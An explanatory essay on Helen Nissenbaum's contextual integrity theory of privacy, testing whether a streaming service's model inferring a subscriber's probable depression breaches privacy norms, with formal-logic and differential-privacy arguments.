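# Whether AI Inference Alone Can Breach the Norms of Contextual Integrity

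## Contextual integrity, inference and four test cases

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who teaches information science at Cornell Tech. It holds that privacy consists in personal information moving in the ways people rightly expect in a given part of social life, rather than in secrecy or control over one's own data. Patients who talk to their doctors and taxpayers who report their earnings therefore lose no privacy by doing so. Nissenbaum introduced the idea in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, because she found older theories unsatisfactory on that question. Her later book *Privacy in Context* gave the first comprehensive account of the theory. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* criticizes the theory but grants that it is now a dominant theory of privacy, and perhaps the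 dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

Suppose a woman pays for a music-streaming service. Over one winter she starts listening at three in the morning, mostly to the same dozen slow songs, and the service's model for predicting what listeners want next classifies her as probably depressed. She has told nobody. The service bought no data about her and passed none on. The model had only her listening history, which she gave the service willingly and which it needs to work. Whether the service has violated her privacy is a hard question for a theory about how information moves, since it is not obvious that any information has moved.

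### Four theses

Most later writers work from the version of the theory in Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), which divides it into four theses, each adding to the one before.

Nissenbaum begins with the claim that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, which doesn't require keeping information still. She thinks people who talk of trading privacy for security or convenience have implicitly defined privacy as stopping flows. A flow that security needs may be appropriate, in which case there is nothing to trade. She chose "flow" as a neutral term for the passage of information from one or more parties to another, and rejected "share", "collect", "disseminate" and others because each brings in assumptions that the theory ought to state openly. Read strictly, then, a flow needs a sender and a recipient. *Data Governance for Generative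 and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term more loosely. It describes an AI agent that services loans and infers, only from what a borrower supplied, that she is a woman in a small town, and it counts that inference as "an information flow she did not initiate".

Flows of personal information are appropriate when they conform to the informational norms of their context, or at least do not violate them. A context is a domain of social life, such as healthcare, education or commerce, with its own roles, activities, kinds of information and purposes. Nissenbaum admits that she once underplayed the purposes, and now takes them to define what a context is. An informational norm, which she also calls a privacy norm, is a social rule about which flows of personal information are appropriate in a context. It may be a law or an unwritten rule. For example, coworkers don't ask about each other's salaries,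 but landlords expect to see a tenant's finances, and on her account a tenant who shows them gives up no privacy.

In 2004 she sorted these norms into two groups. Norms of appropriateness, as Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, limit what kinds of information people may reveal in a context, and norms of distribution govern how it passes from party to party. Course slides on the theory from UT Austin list "inferred" under distribution, alongside "volunteered" and "mandated". So the idea that people learn things by inference is old in this literature, but one word in a list doesn't settle whether a company that infers something from its own files has taken part in an information flow.

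Under the third thesis, a complete norm has values for five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the information type, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Consent is the best-known transmission principle, but others include confidentiality, payment, a warrant and reciprocity. The subject, sender and recipient are identified by the roles in which they act, such as doctor, employer or shopkeeper. A description that omits a parameter is ambiguous. Nissenbaum's example is someone who defends a video camera by pointing out that anyone could have seen the people it films. This defence overlooks the transmission principle, because passers-by can look back at each other but nobody can look back at whoever watches through the camera, so reciprocity is lost.

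The fourth thesis concerns how to judge the norms themselves, and an example makes it easier to follow.

### A patient, a doctor and an employer

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the parameters with a patient who gives a doctor her medical data for a check-up. Suppose she says that she sleeps badly and has stopped caring about her work, and the doctor diagnoses depression. The comparison below covers that conversation and two others that might follow it.

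| Parameter | Patient tells doctor | Doctor tells employer | Patient tells employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | the patient | the patient | the patient, as employee |
| Sender | the patient | the doctor | the employee |
| Recipient | the doctor | the employer | the employer |
| Information type | symptoms | diagnosis | diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | in confidence, for treatment | without her knowledge | by her own choice, to ask for shorter hours |

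The patient's conversation with her doctor is an ordinary flow of information. The doctor's call to the employer departs from the long-standing norm of medical confidentiality. Yet if the patient tells the employer herself, the employer learns the same thing and nobody has done anything wrong. This is why Nissenbaum resists any theory that looks only at whether information is "sensitive".

The table leaves out an inference made in the surgery, where the patient reported symptoms and the doctor worked out a diagnosis from them. Nobody minds, because patients go to doctors for that. If the employer had reached the same conclusion from sick days and late log-ins, the information type would still be a diagnosis, or a guess at one, but there would be no sender to record.

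### When a departure is a violation

If a doctor does ring an employer, Nissenbaum would call that a prima facie violation, meaning a violation at first sight, pending evaluation. Her own hypotheticals are a priest who divulges a confession and a Census Bureau that shares raw records with the immigration service. She requires the evaluation because many new flows are highly beneficial and because a theory that always favoured custom could not be used to criticise it. She therefore presumes in favour of the entrenched norm, then compares the old and new flows in three layers.

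The evaluator first considers whose interests are helped or harmed. The patient may lose her job, while the employer would like the healthiest staff it can get. Next come ethical and political values, such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of speech. Most privacy debates end about here, with each side pressing its claims. Nissenbaum adds the purposes of the context. Patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors, switch between doctors or avoid care, which harms their own health and other people's and so undermines the purpose of healthcare. But if a disease is contagious, the purposes of healthcare may support reporting it to public health officials even if the patient objects.

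Shvartzshnaider and Duddu insist on separating the two stages, so that the evaluator first describes whether a flow departs from a norm and then judges the departure morally. According to privaci.info's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, the descriptive stage has three possible outcomes. The flow conforms, it breaches a norm, or there is a lacuna, meaning that no norm covers it. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If there is a breach or a lacuna, the evaluator goes on to the three layers. Nissenbaum (2025), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, a lecture with the same title as the 2004 article, kept all of this, including the five parameters and a check whose answers are "yes", "no" and "other".

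*Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive…* names two ways the procedure can fail, the problem of invalid comparison and the problem of the prevailing norm, and warns that either can lead an evaluator to miss a violation and legitimise the technology behind it. Nissenbaum had already answered part of this criticism in 2019, writing that she had come to see that countless new practices have no sensible precursor, and that an evaluator can map the flow and go straight to the three layers without one. Her answer to the charge that norms may simply reflect what powerful people prefer is more of a hope that honest evaluation will expose a bad convention as readily as it defends a good one.

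### Inference and its products

Inference here means producing new information from old, which is how *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) describes AI inference. An inferred attribute is a fact or estimate about a person that nobody supplied and that someone derived from other data. Nissenbaum compares the process to a food chain, in which analysts derive higher-order data from the lower-order data they already have.

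Nissenbaum takes one of her examples from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. At a party, a priest mentions that the first person ever to confess to him admitted to a murder. Later, another guest greets the priest and says he was the first person to confess to him. Anyone who heard both remarks now knows that the guest is a murderer, though neither speaker said so. "Lower" and "higher" are relative terms, so the same item can be both. For example, a diagnosis is higher-order relative to the symptoms and lower-order relative to an insurance risk score. The inferred attribute also doesn't need to have had a name beforehand. Data brokers coined "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people of low net worth in the countryside. Nissenbaum sees little difference for privacy between that label and "heart disease", since both single people out for different treatment.

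Inference alone means deriving an attribute of a person without sharing that attribute, or the data behind it, with any new party. A use norm is a rule about what a person or organization may do with information it already has, other than share it. Much of the dispute is about whether contextual integrity contains any use norms.

### The four cases

The streaming service can do four things with what its model has worked out.

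1. It sells the label "probably depressed" to an insurer.
2. It keeps the label and uses it to choose which advertisements the subscriber sees. No advertiser learns who she is or what the label says, even if she clicks.
3. It stores the label, and nothing acts on it.
4. It never records a label. Her probable depression exists only in the model's internal numbers while the model chooses the next song.

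These cases are invented but not far-fetched. According to the Australian consumer group CHOICE (*How much of your personal data does Spotify collect?*), Spotify identifies playlists that go with activities and emotional states as part of what it offers advertisers. This is close to case 2, except that Spotify attributes the mood to a playlist rather than a person. The digital-rights group Access Now (2021) objected to a Spotify patent on detecting a user's emotional state from speech in order to recommend music. Spotify replied that it had never implemented the technology and had no plans to.

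The label is a guess, and on present evidence a poor one. Surana, Goyal and Alluri (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Measures of Active Music Listening*, compared six months of listening by 541 users of the music site Last.fm with their scores on a standard questionnaire about psychological distress. More distressed users listened in more sessions and repeated songs more often, but both correlations were only 0.16, and the average sound of the music did not differ significantly between users at high risk and users at no risk. Li and Ren (2026), in *How much can music listening habits tell us about mental health?*, fitted several kinds of model to a survey of 736 volunteers. The best model explained about 7% of the variation in self-rated depression, and they conclude that musical preference is not a usable marker for an individual. A service with years of time-stamped logs may do better than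 a questionnaire about genres. Still, the label is far from a diagnosis, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum make the same complaint about a well-known study that claimed to find markers of depression in the colours of people's Instagram photos. The question remains even when the label is wrong, because an insurer can still use it to charge someone more.

Ordinary recommenders do something like Case 4. Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, trained a music recommender only on the listening histories of 8,663 Last.fm users. The model turns each history into a list of numbers that represents the user's taste. The researchers then trained a second network to guess a user's gender from those numbers, and it reached 67% balanced accuracy, against 50% for chance. The second network had to learn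 from users whose gender was known, and the study tested gender rather than depression, so for depression the case remains a supposition. Deleting a user's records, or even retraining from scratch, does not reliably remove such traces, as *LEGO* (2025) points out, because no record ever stated the attribute. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that machine learning can sort people for different treatment without any intermediate concept, but she set the possibility aside as too speculative for her article.

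Selling the label to an insurer is a plain breach on every reading of the theory. All five parameters are specified: the service is the sender, the insurer is the recipient, the subscriber is the subject, the information concerns her mental health, and the transmission principle is sale. Ordinary norms about health information do not permit this. Someone who doubted that any norm yet covers a music company's guesses would have to treat the case as a lacuna, a gap in the norms, but the evaluation would still count against the sale. The insurer gains at her expense, possibly because of a wrong guess, and listeners who heard of such sales would start to watch what they play, which defeats the point of a music service.

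The dispute concerns cases 2 to 4. For the advertisements, the subject and the information type are easy to identify, and the recipient would have to be the service, which had the listening history all along. The sender is harder to identify, because the listener sent songs, not a statement about her health, and it is doubtful that a model counts as a party that could send anything. The three outcomes of the descriptive stage all presuppose a flow to check, so the procedure cannot start without one. If there is a flow, someone has to decide whether the norms of entertainment or those of healthcare govern it. The stored label raises the same difficulty before anyone has treated her differently, and case 4 does not even involve a label.

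There are four main answers. The strictest is that a flow runs between parties, so whatever the service does wrong in cases 2 to 4, it does not breach contextual integrity. Nissenbaum, by contrast, argues that the norms for a kind of information still hold when a company learns it by analysis, so existing norms already cover what the model inferred. Others think the theory has a gap and would fill it with rules on inference and use. These could take the form of a sixth parameter for use, which Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add, or a separate check on derivation like the one in *SkillPrivus* (2026), an audit of add-on skills for AI agents. Still others look outside the theory and locate the wrong either in the service knowing such a thing about her or in the harm caused by using that knowledge. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) proposes measuring privacy by that harm.

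## The view that no breach occurs without a transfer

The strictest view takes literally Nissenbaum's description of a flow as passing from party to party. When the streaming service's model infers that a subscriber is probably depressed, no information passes between parties, so there is no flow to judge against a norm.

### What the wording supports

The word "flow" slightly supports this reading. The terms Nissenbaum rejected in its favour, including "transmit" and "receive", all describe information moving from one party to another, and "infer", "analyse" and "use" are not among them. This is modest evidence, since a list of near-synonyms can hardly set the limits of a theory. But it fits her requirement that all five parameters be specified, since an inference has no sender to specify.

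Nissenbaum's 2004 norms also support this view. *Privacy in Context* (Radics, 2009), a set of course slides with the same title as Nissenbaum's book, summarizes the norms of appropriateness as covering information that a context allows, expects or demands. For the norms of distribution, the slides list free choice, discretion, confidentiality, need, entitlement and obligation. These are all terms on which one person lets another have information. A subscriber who plays a song at three in the morning gives a music service information it expects to get, and any inference the service then draws from it involves no further transfer.

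The same slides also contain the best textual evidence against the strict reading. The scenarios Radics takes from Nissenbaum's work include consumer profiling and data mining, where the worry is the analysis of many records together rather than any single record. Nissenbaum's book also lists aggregation and analysis as one of three kinds of threat from digital technology, so she was considering analysis early on. A defender of the strict reading can answer that she describes all three as capacities to disrupt patterns of data flow, and that profiling firms usually buy records and sell profiles, so there are plenty of transfers to which the theory applies. This is a fair answer, but Nissenbaum herself does not accept the strict reading of her words.

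### A narrower definition of flow

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy*, remove the ambiguity. Seeking a mathematical definition of privacy, they define a flow as "a directed transit of information between exactly two entities", with each flow concerning a single item of data. They classify anything a holder does with data short of sharing it as governance, or as delegated governance when the data belong to someone else. Their examples of governance include safekeeping, quality control and deletion. On these definitions, a service that analyses its subscribers' listening histories, labels them and chooses their advertisements is governing their data, and no flow occurs.

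They note that contextual integrity uses "flow" more broadly than they do. Their paper shows what a consistent strict theory looks like, but this difference makes it weak evidence for what Nissenbaum meant.

The definition also has a weakness, because Ziller and colleagues count software systems as entities, alongside people and companies. If the recommender is an entity, the service's database sends it the subscriber's log, and a flow occurs inside the company after all. The obvious fix is to treat the software as part of the company that runs it. *Privacy Policy Specification and Audit in a Fixed-Point Logic* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) does something like this when it translates the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, an American financial privacy law, into logic. If a bank's attorney sends a message on the bank's behalf, the paper's formula treats the bank as the sender. By the same convention,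 a model or an employee working for the service counts as part of the service.

A bigger difficulty is that Ziller and colleagues measure a message's content as the most that anyone could derive from it, "including the information obtained by any computation", and define privacy as the sender's ability to limit that amount. In one of their examples, a person who says "I am an identical twin" also sends information about a sibling's sex and genes. The music subscriber could not limit what a computation might derive from the log she sent. By this definition she lost privacy when she pressed play, and she would have lost just as much if the service had never run a model. Someone who holds that privacy is lost only in a transfer can therefore still find a loss in cases 2 to 4, but one that happened earlier than the complaint assumes.

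### The formal model and a worked trace

Nissenbaum also wrote a mathematical version of the theory with three computer scientists. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) formalises "some aspects" of contextual integrity in a logical framework for norms about the transmission of personal information. The framework uses temporal logic, which can express rules about what must have happened before an action or must happen after it. Barth and colleagues report that it captures many of the privacy notions in American statutes on health, children's and financial data.

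As Radics sets out the notation, the model has a set of agents $P$ and a set of attributes $T$, such as "address" or "diagnosis". A knowledge state $\kappa$ is a list of triples $(p, q, t)$, each meaning that agent $p$ knows attribute $t$ of agent $q$. Agents also have roles, which can change. Every message $m$ has a content, which is a set of pairs of a person and an attribute. If $p$ sends $m$ to $q$, then $q$ comes to know what $m$ contains:

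$$\kappa' = \kappa \cup \big(\{q\} \times \mathrm{content}(m)\big)$$

A computation rule $(t, t')$ allows an agent who knows $t$ to work out $t'$. A trace records the system's history as a sequence of knowledge states, role states and actions.

In this model, the streaming cases have three agents (the subscriber $u$, the service $s$ and the insurer $i$) and one computation rule, (listening, depression).

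| Step | Action | What the action adds to the knowledge state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u$ sends $s$ her plays | $(s, u, \text{listening})$ |
| 2 | $s$ applies the computation rule | $(s, u, \text{depression})$ |
| 3 (case 1 only) | $s$ sends $i$ the label | $(i, u, \text{depression})$ |

Case 3, the stored label, stops after step 2. In Case 2, $s$ then shows $u$ an advertisement, but this gives nobody any new personal information.

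The trace now needs a norm to test it against. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, a later paper from the same research programme, give a simplified rule about health records:

$$\forall p_1,p_2,m,q,t,\tau.\ \ \mathrm{send}(p_1,p_2,m,\tau)\wedge \mathrm{tagged}(m,q,t)\ \supset$$
$$\neg\,\mathrm{attr\_in}(t,\mathrm{phi})\ \vee\ \big(\mathrm{inrole}(p_2,\mathrm{doctorOf}(q),\tau)\wedge \mathrm{purp}(m,\mathrm{treatment})\big)$$
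$$\vee\ \exists \tau'.\,\big(\tau'<\tau\wedge \mathrm{consents}(q,\mathrm{sendaction}(p_1,p_2,(q,t)),\tau')\big)$$

In English, if $p_1$ sends $p_2$ a message at time $\tau$, and the message carries attribute $t$ of person $q$, then at least one of these must be true: $t$ is not protected health information ("phi"), the recipient is $q$'s doctor and the purpose is treatment, or $q$ consented to the transmission beforehand. Datta and colleagues wrote this with hospitals in mind, but here it can stand for the ordinary social norm about health information.

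The formula holds in case 3. The only message is the one in step 1, and it carries listening history, which is not health information. Step 2 involves no message, so the formula, which begins "if someone sends", is automatically true there. The formula also holds in case 2, because the advertisement carries no attribute of anybody. In case 1, however, the service sends a health attribute to an insurer, who is not the subscriber's doctor, without her consent. All three alternatives fail, so the formula is false.

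Replacing the health rule with another rule of the same form would change nothing for case 3. Datta and colleagues sort norms into positive ones, of which a transmission must satisfy at least one, and negative ones, all of which it must satisfy, but both kinds apply to transmissions. They mention in a footnote that their logic can also handle uses of information and can therefore express policies "more general than transmission principles". Someone who holds the strict view could cite that footnote as support, since it implies that a rule about use goes beyond the theory's own kind of rule.

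The model's assignment of knowledge to agents rather than roles deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Nissenbaum identifies senders and recipients by the capacity in which they act, and in case 2 one company acts both as a music provider and as a seller of advertising. If capacities are what count, the subscriber's history has passed from a music provider to an advertising business, so a transfer has occurred within a single firm. The formal model cannot represent this transfer, because whatever $s$ knows in one role it knows in all of them.

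Defenders of the strict view would reply that people carry their knowledge from role to role all the time. A doctor who meets her patient at a party still knows his diagnosis, but no information flowed when she walked in. That seems right for the doctor, but it is less convincing for a company that can decide which of its departments may open which files. Defenders of the strict view need a reason to treat the two cases alike.

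### What counts as the content of a message

The result for case 3 depends on what the modeller puts into $\mathrm{content}(m)$. In the trace above, the subscriber's message contains only her listening history. Suppose the content of a message also includes everything the computation rules can extract from it, as it does for Ziller and colleagues. Then her message in step 1 contains (u, listening) and (u, depression). She has sent health information to a company that is not her doctor, and she never consented to sending it, so the formula is false at step 1.

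This is a problem for the strict view, which was meant to find no breach in cases 2 to 4, but it does not show that inference is a breach. The formula fails in the same way in all four cases, before the service has inferred anything, and the sender who breaks the norm is the subscriber herself, by listening to music. The formula would treat a service that left the log alone the same as one that mined it. Closing the content under the rules keeps the principle that breaches happen only in transfers, but makes it much less plausible.

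In Datta and colleagues' version, the sender tags each message with the attributes it carries. The subscriber's app would tag her plays as listening history, and step 1 would pass. But the check depends on the sender tagging accurately. In case 1 the service is the sender, and if it tags the label as "marketing segment 14", the sale to the insurer also passes unless an auditor inspects the message's contents.

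Derived data can escape transfer rules in another way. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, an outside company that receives customer data from a bank may not pass it to other outsiders unless the bank could lawfully have sent it to them directly. DeYoung and colleagues sketch this as a recursive formula, in which the permission to send a message $m$ depends on whether the previous holder could have sent that same $m$, so the restriction applies to each new holder. If the outside company computes a score from $m$, the score is a new message, and the formula does not cover it.

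Computation rules also cannot express inferences that are only probable. A rule that derives a city from a postal address is sound, but one that derives depression from the songs someone plays is not, because listening predicts depression poorly. Applied strictly, the model would not treat the service as knowing anything about the subscriber's mental health, even in case 1, where the service sells the label.

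### The argument from differential privacy

Computer scientists have argued for a similar conclusion with a theory in which probability is central. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results about a group while limiting what they reveal because any one member took part. The usual method is to add random noise to the results. In the definition that Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, discuss, an algorithm $\mathcal{M}$ meets the standard if, for any two databases $X$ and $X'$ that differ in a single entry, and any set $S$ of possible results,

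$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(X)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(X')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often zero. When $\delta = 0$, one person's record can make a result at most about 10% more likely if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 2.7 times as likely if $\varepsilon = 1$, and nearly 3,000 times as likely if $\varepsilon = 8$. Benthall and Cummings report that recent practitioners prefer values of $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 8, so calling a method differentially private guarantees little by itself.

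In 2021 the US Census Bureau was preparing to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy. A working paper by Kenny and colleagues tested how accurately race and ethnicity could be predicted from surname and neighbourhood for about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The predictions were about as accurate with the protected data as with the 2010 data, which Kenny and colleagues took as a sign that the protection might not be universal. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) rejected that interpretation in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. Its ten signatories included Cynthia Dwork, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, three of the four people who introduced differential privacy.

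Their example is Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Because medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, anyone who hears that Mr. S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer. Those studies were done before he was born, so they cannot have violated his privacy. "To conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack," they write. Predicting ethnicity from a surname and an address likewise applies a general pattern to facts that somebody already had about a person. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* makes the same argument. It predicts that each census respondent belongs to the majority race of their block, argues that the Census Bureau intends people to be able to do this, and labels the exercise a "simple inference non-attack".

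On this argument, the streaming service starts with a scientific finding about people in general, that those who replay slow songs at night tend to report more distress. It combines this with a log the subscriber supplied herself, which shows that she plays slow songs at night, and concludes that she is probably depressed. If Mr. S has no complaint, it is hard to see what hers would be.

The main reply is that differential privacy protects people's participation in a dataset, whereas the subscriber objects to being labelled. Suppose the service pays 5,000 volunteers to fill in a questionnaire about depression and trains a model on their answers and listening histories. If the training satisfies the inequality with a small $\varepsilon$, each volunteer can be confident that the model would have come out much the same without her. The subscriber was not a volunteer, so the model would have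 come out exactly the same without her. The guarantee holds perfectly for her, and the service still labels her. Bun and colleagues would agree with all of this. They have shown that the training did her no wrong, which leaves open whether the labelling did.

*Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* makes the limit precise for a related standard, which protects only the sensitive answers in the training data and treats everything else as public. People can run a model trained under this standard on the public information and recover the protected answers with high accuracy. The paper argues that this is consistent with the standard, which only limits an attacker's advantage over someone who makes the best possible prediction from the public information alone. At $\varepsilon = 0$ that advantage is zero. So even if a volunteer did answer the questionnaire, the standard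 keeps her answer only as hidden as her songs allow, and the better songs predict depression, the less hidden it is.

Bun and colleagues also test whether a prediction is about an individual by changing the person's details. Changing "smoker" to "non-smoker", or moving the person across the country, changes the prediction, and they conclude that it is about a statistical relationship and not about the person. For the subscriber, this sensitivity looks more like evidence that the prediction is about her, because a fixed model's label depends only on her log. If the step that produces the label had to satisfy the inequality, it would fail for every $\varepsilon$ when $\delta = 0$, since replacing her log with a cheerful one makes a certain result impossible.

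The usual version of differential privacy assumes a trusted curator who holds everyone's raw records, and it applies only to what the curator publishes. In cases 2 to 4 the service is the curator and publishes nothing, so differential privacy can't settle whether the service's inferences breach a norm.

In the local version, people don't trust the curator, so they add noise to their own data before sending it. Ziller and colleagues prove that a message protected this way reveals at most $\log_2 e^{\varepsilon}$ bits (roughly $1.44\varepsilon$) about the sender's true record. This does limit what a service can infer about a person from her own data. But it is of little use to a music subscriber, because the service can't play a song without knowing which one she asked for.

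The smoking argument still shows that it matters how the inputs were obtained. Whether anyone wronged Mr. S depends on how they learned that he smokes, and on the strict view the same test applies to the listening history. But nearly everyone knows what smoking does, so a man who mentions that he smokes knows roughly what he is revealing. The subscriber doesn't know what her songs suggest, and she could have read all of the service's terms without finding out. The inference from her songs also relies on other people's answers to a questionnaire. Benthall and Cummings note that writers on relational and group privacy have argued that data about one person can support inferences about others who share relevant characteristics.

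Ziller and colleagues try to separate inferences that violate privacy from those that don't. In their example, someone takes part in a differentially private trial of an obesity drug. They hold that concluding the participant is probably overweight is no violation, but that learning the participant's exact weight can be one. By that standard, inferring from a subscriber's music that she is probably depressed is not a violation either. But the distinction depends on precision. If the service's model improved until it could name the month in which an episode began, it would seem that the inference could now be a violation, even though no new information had left her phone. A view that ties privacy to transfers cannot explain that change.

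### An attempt to join the two theories

Benthall and Cummings propose to bring differential privacy into contextual integrity. They object that the theory currently assumes a complete piece of information about a single person, and so handles noise, estimates and databases badly. To fix this, they propose adding a sixth element to each norm, the transmission property. This differs from Datta's sixth parameter, which is for use. Unlike a transmission principle, which is normative, a transmission property is a technical fact about how somebody produced or sent the information, such as "with Gaussian noise added" or "within a 95% confidence interval".

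They test the idea on the census tables that American states use to redraw electoral districts. The Census Bureau is the sender, residents are the subjects, and the people who redraw the districts and the general public are the recipients. The attributes include race, age and location, and federal law forbids any publication that identifies individuals. Before 2020 the Bureau protected people by swapping individuals or their characteristics in the database. For 2020 it switched to differential privacy. All five parameters are the same under both methods, and only the sixth element differs. Yet the Bureau's own researchers had found that most Americans could still be re-identified after swapping, so whether the publication is lawful can depend on the method. The sixth element also has to include the value of $\varepsilon$, since an infinite $\varepsilon$ protects nobody and an $\varepsilon$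 of zero makes the tables useless for drawing districts.

For the streaming service, this improves the description of case 1, where the information sold is a guess, because the norm can now take into account how good the guess is. It doesn't help with cases 2 to 4, because a transmission property describes a flow, which still needs a sender and a recipient.

Benthall and Cummings also raise, but do not resolve, the question of who the subject is, and what information about them has passed, when a company hands over a model trained on many people's data. Suppose the music service sold its depression model to the insurer but kept every label to itself. The insurer could then run the model on any customer whose listening history it could get. The sale would clearly be a transfer between two parties, yet the music subscriber might not be the subject of anything the insurer received.

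### What the strict view finds wrong in cases 2 to 4

The strict view concerns which theory applies, and the service may still be at fault. There is a version of this view in moral philosophy that does not depend on Nissenbaum's definitions. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends the "Inference Principle", on which an agent who obtains information legitimately can infer whatever she wants from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Under this principle, if the service legitimately holds facts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ about the subscriber, and $\gamma$ follows from them, it may infer $\gamma$. Mainz adds that an inference can still diminish a person's privacy in a non-normative sense, leaving her with less privacy without violating her right to it.

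The argument then depends on the word "legitimately". Mainz considers a man who asks for two facts knowing what they jointly reveal, and knowing that the other person does not realise this and would not want him to find out. Mainz allows that one might say the man obtained the facts by deceit, in which case the principle does not protect his inference. The same could be said of a streaming service that keeps years of time-stamped logs because it knows they track mood, but tells subscribers only that it wants to recommend songs. The fault would lie in the collection, and would be the same in cases 2, 3 and 4. Ziller and colleagues' definition also points to the moment of collection, because that is when the subscriber lost any ability to limit what her data revealed.

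If the service promised to use her history only for recommendations, using it to target advertisements breaks that promise. If it times those advertisements for the hours when she is lowest, to sell her things she will regret buying, it exploits her. Neither objection depends on a theory of information flow, and someone who holds the strict view would say that calling them breaches of privacy only obscures what was wrong.

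Proponents of the strict view worry about the stored label because of what might happen to it. A thief could copy it, a court could order the service to produce it, or a buyer could acquire the company along with its files. Each of these would be an ordinary transfer, and the risk of one is a good reason to delete the label now. But on the strict view, if the label is erased without having been transferred, the subscriber's privacy was never breached.

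On the strict view, Case 4 is the least objectionable, because there is no label for anyone to steal or demand. One can reach this result without believing, as some do, that machines cannot invade privacy at all. The music the service recommends could still change the result. If the model fills the listener's home screen with playlists for hard nights and her flatmate glances at it, the service has passed information about her to another person, which is a transfer under the strict view.

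## The view that existing norms already cover inferred information

Nissenbaum rejects the strict reading because it gives companies too easy a defense. If a woman chooses not to tell a shop that she is pregnant and the shop infers it from her purchases, the shop can say that it only analyzed information she had already provided. Nissenbaum thinks this defense is wrong and that contextual integrity can explain why, largely with its existing concepts.

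### Three premises of the data industry

Her 2019 article attributes three premises to companies that trade in personal data. The first is that they are entitled to the lower-order data because customers gave it in exchange for a service, on terms the companies wrote into their privacy policies. The second is that this data is their property, which they may buy, sell, swap or acquire by taking over another company that has it. The third is that if they assembled the data legitimately, they compromise nobody's privacy by deriving more from it. She writes that anyone who disputes the third premise can expect objections based on the First Amendment, the right to think and do research, and an owner's right to enjoy its property.

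People who hold the strict view accept only the last premise. They can object to most sales and to data that a company obtained by deceit, so Nissenbaum's objections to the first two premises don't apply to them, and the dispute with them is about derivation.

She attributes the appeal of the last premise to a belief that privacy constraints pass unchanged up the data chain, from the original data to what is inferred from it. In her example, a medical insurer acquires the data of a fitness-tracking company, whose users had shared their weight, step counts and calorie intake under permissive privacy terms. The insurer uses these data to predict who has a heart condition, and applies the same terms to the predictions. She says it fits common sense better for constraints to pass down the chain, so that the rules about pregnancy would also cover data on toiletries and vitamins from which pregnancy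 can be inferred.

The downward direction has precedents. Americans came to restrict the flow of Social Security numbers once it was clear how much fraud the numbers made possible, and after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 many people demanded tighter limits on telephone metadata, which the police had previously felt free to collect. Her most vivid example is fertilizer. The amount in the Oklahoma City bomb would have served a cornfield of about 12.5 acres, and buying it would have raised no suspicion. Nobody defends making a bomb on the ground that each ingredient was harmless, and in 2011 the Department of Homeland Security proposed that buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate should have to register. The analogy suggests that making a thing can be wrong even if nobody uses it. But people forbid unexploded bombs because of the harm they might cause, and holders of the strict view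 already accept that a stored label is dangerous in that way.

Nissenbaum concludes that constraints do not automatically carry over in either direction, from data to inferences or from inferences back to data. If constraints on inferred information always applied to its sources, and if groceries, playlists and a phone's motion sensor all hint at someone's health, nearly every record would have to be treated as a medical record. Being able to derive one thing from another does not settle which norms apply to the result.

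### What the norm forbids

Her reply to the industry starts from a norm about sexual orientation. Suppose a platform may learn a user's orientation only if the user posts it. Facebook might also learn it from a data broker, or by analysing the user's network of friends. On her account, both routes are prima facie prohibited until an evaluation shows that the new practice is defensible. She reasons the same way about heart disease. People expect fairly relaxed rules for the weight and exercise they report to a phone app, and strict medical confidentiality for what a test in a clinic reveals. Heart disease doesn't fall under the relaxed rules just because a company can infer it from the app data. To think it does, she writes, is "to confuse what is possible with what is morally defensible".

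The argument relies heavily on comparing the analysis with the broker's sale. Everyone agrees that the sale breaches the norm, and for the user the result is the same in both cases, since the platform ends up with a fact that the user had kept from it. A strict theorist will answer that Nissenbaum describes a norm for flows "from the user to" Facebook, and that an analysis inside Facebook is not such a flow.

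So the disagreement is about the form of the norm. The health rule that Datta and colleagues formalised begins "if someone sends", and nothing that happens inside one company can break it. Nissenbaum needs a norm that begins with what the platform knows. In the notation of the earlier trace, where $\kappa_\tau$ is the knowledge state at time $\tau$, it would look something like this:

$$(s,u,t)\in\kappa_\tau\ \supset\ \exists m,\tau'.\,\big(\tau'\le\tau\wedge \mathrm{send}(u,s,m,\tau')\wedge \mathrm{tagged}(m,u,t)\big)$$

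In English, if the service $s$ knows attribute $t$ of user $u$, then $u$ must have sent $s$ a message that carried $t$ under that description. In case 3, the stored label, the service knows (u, depression) although no message ever carried it, so the formula is false and the service has breached the norm without passing anything to anyone.

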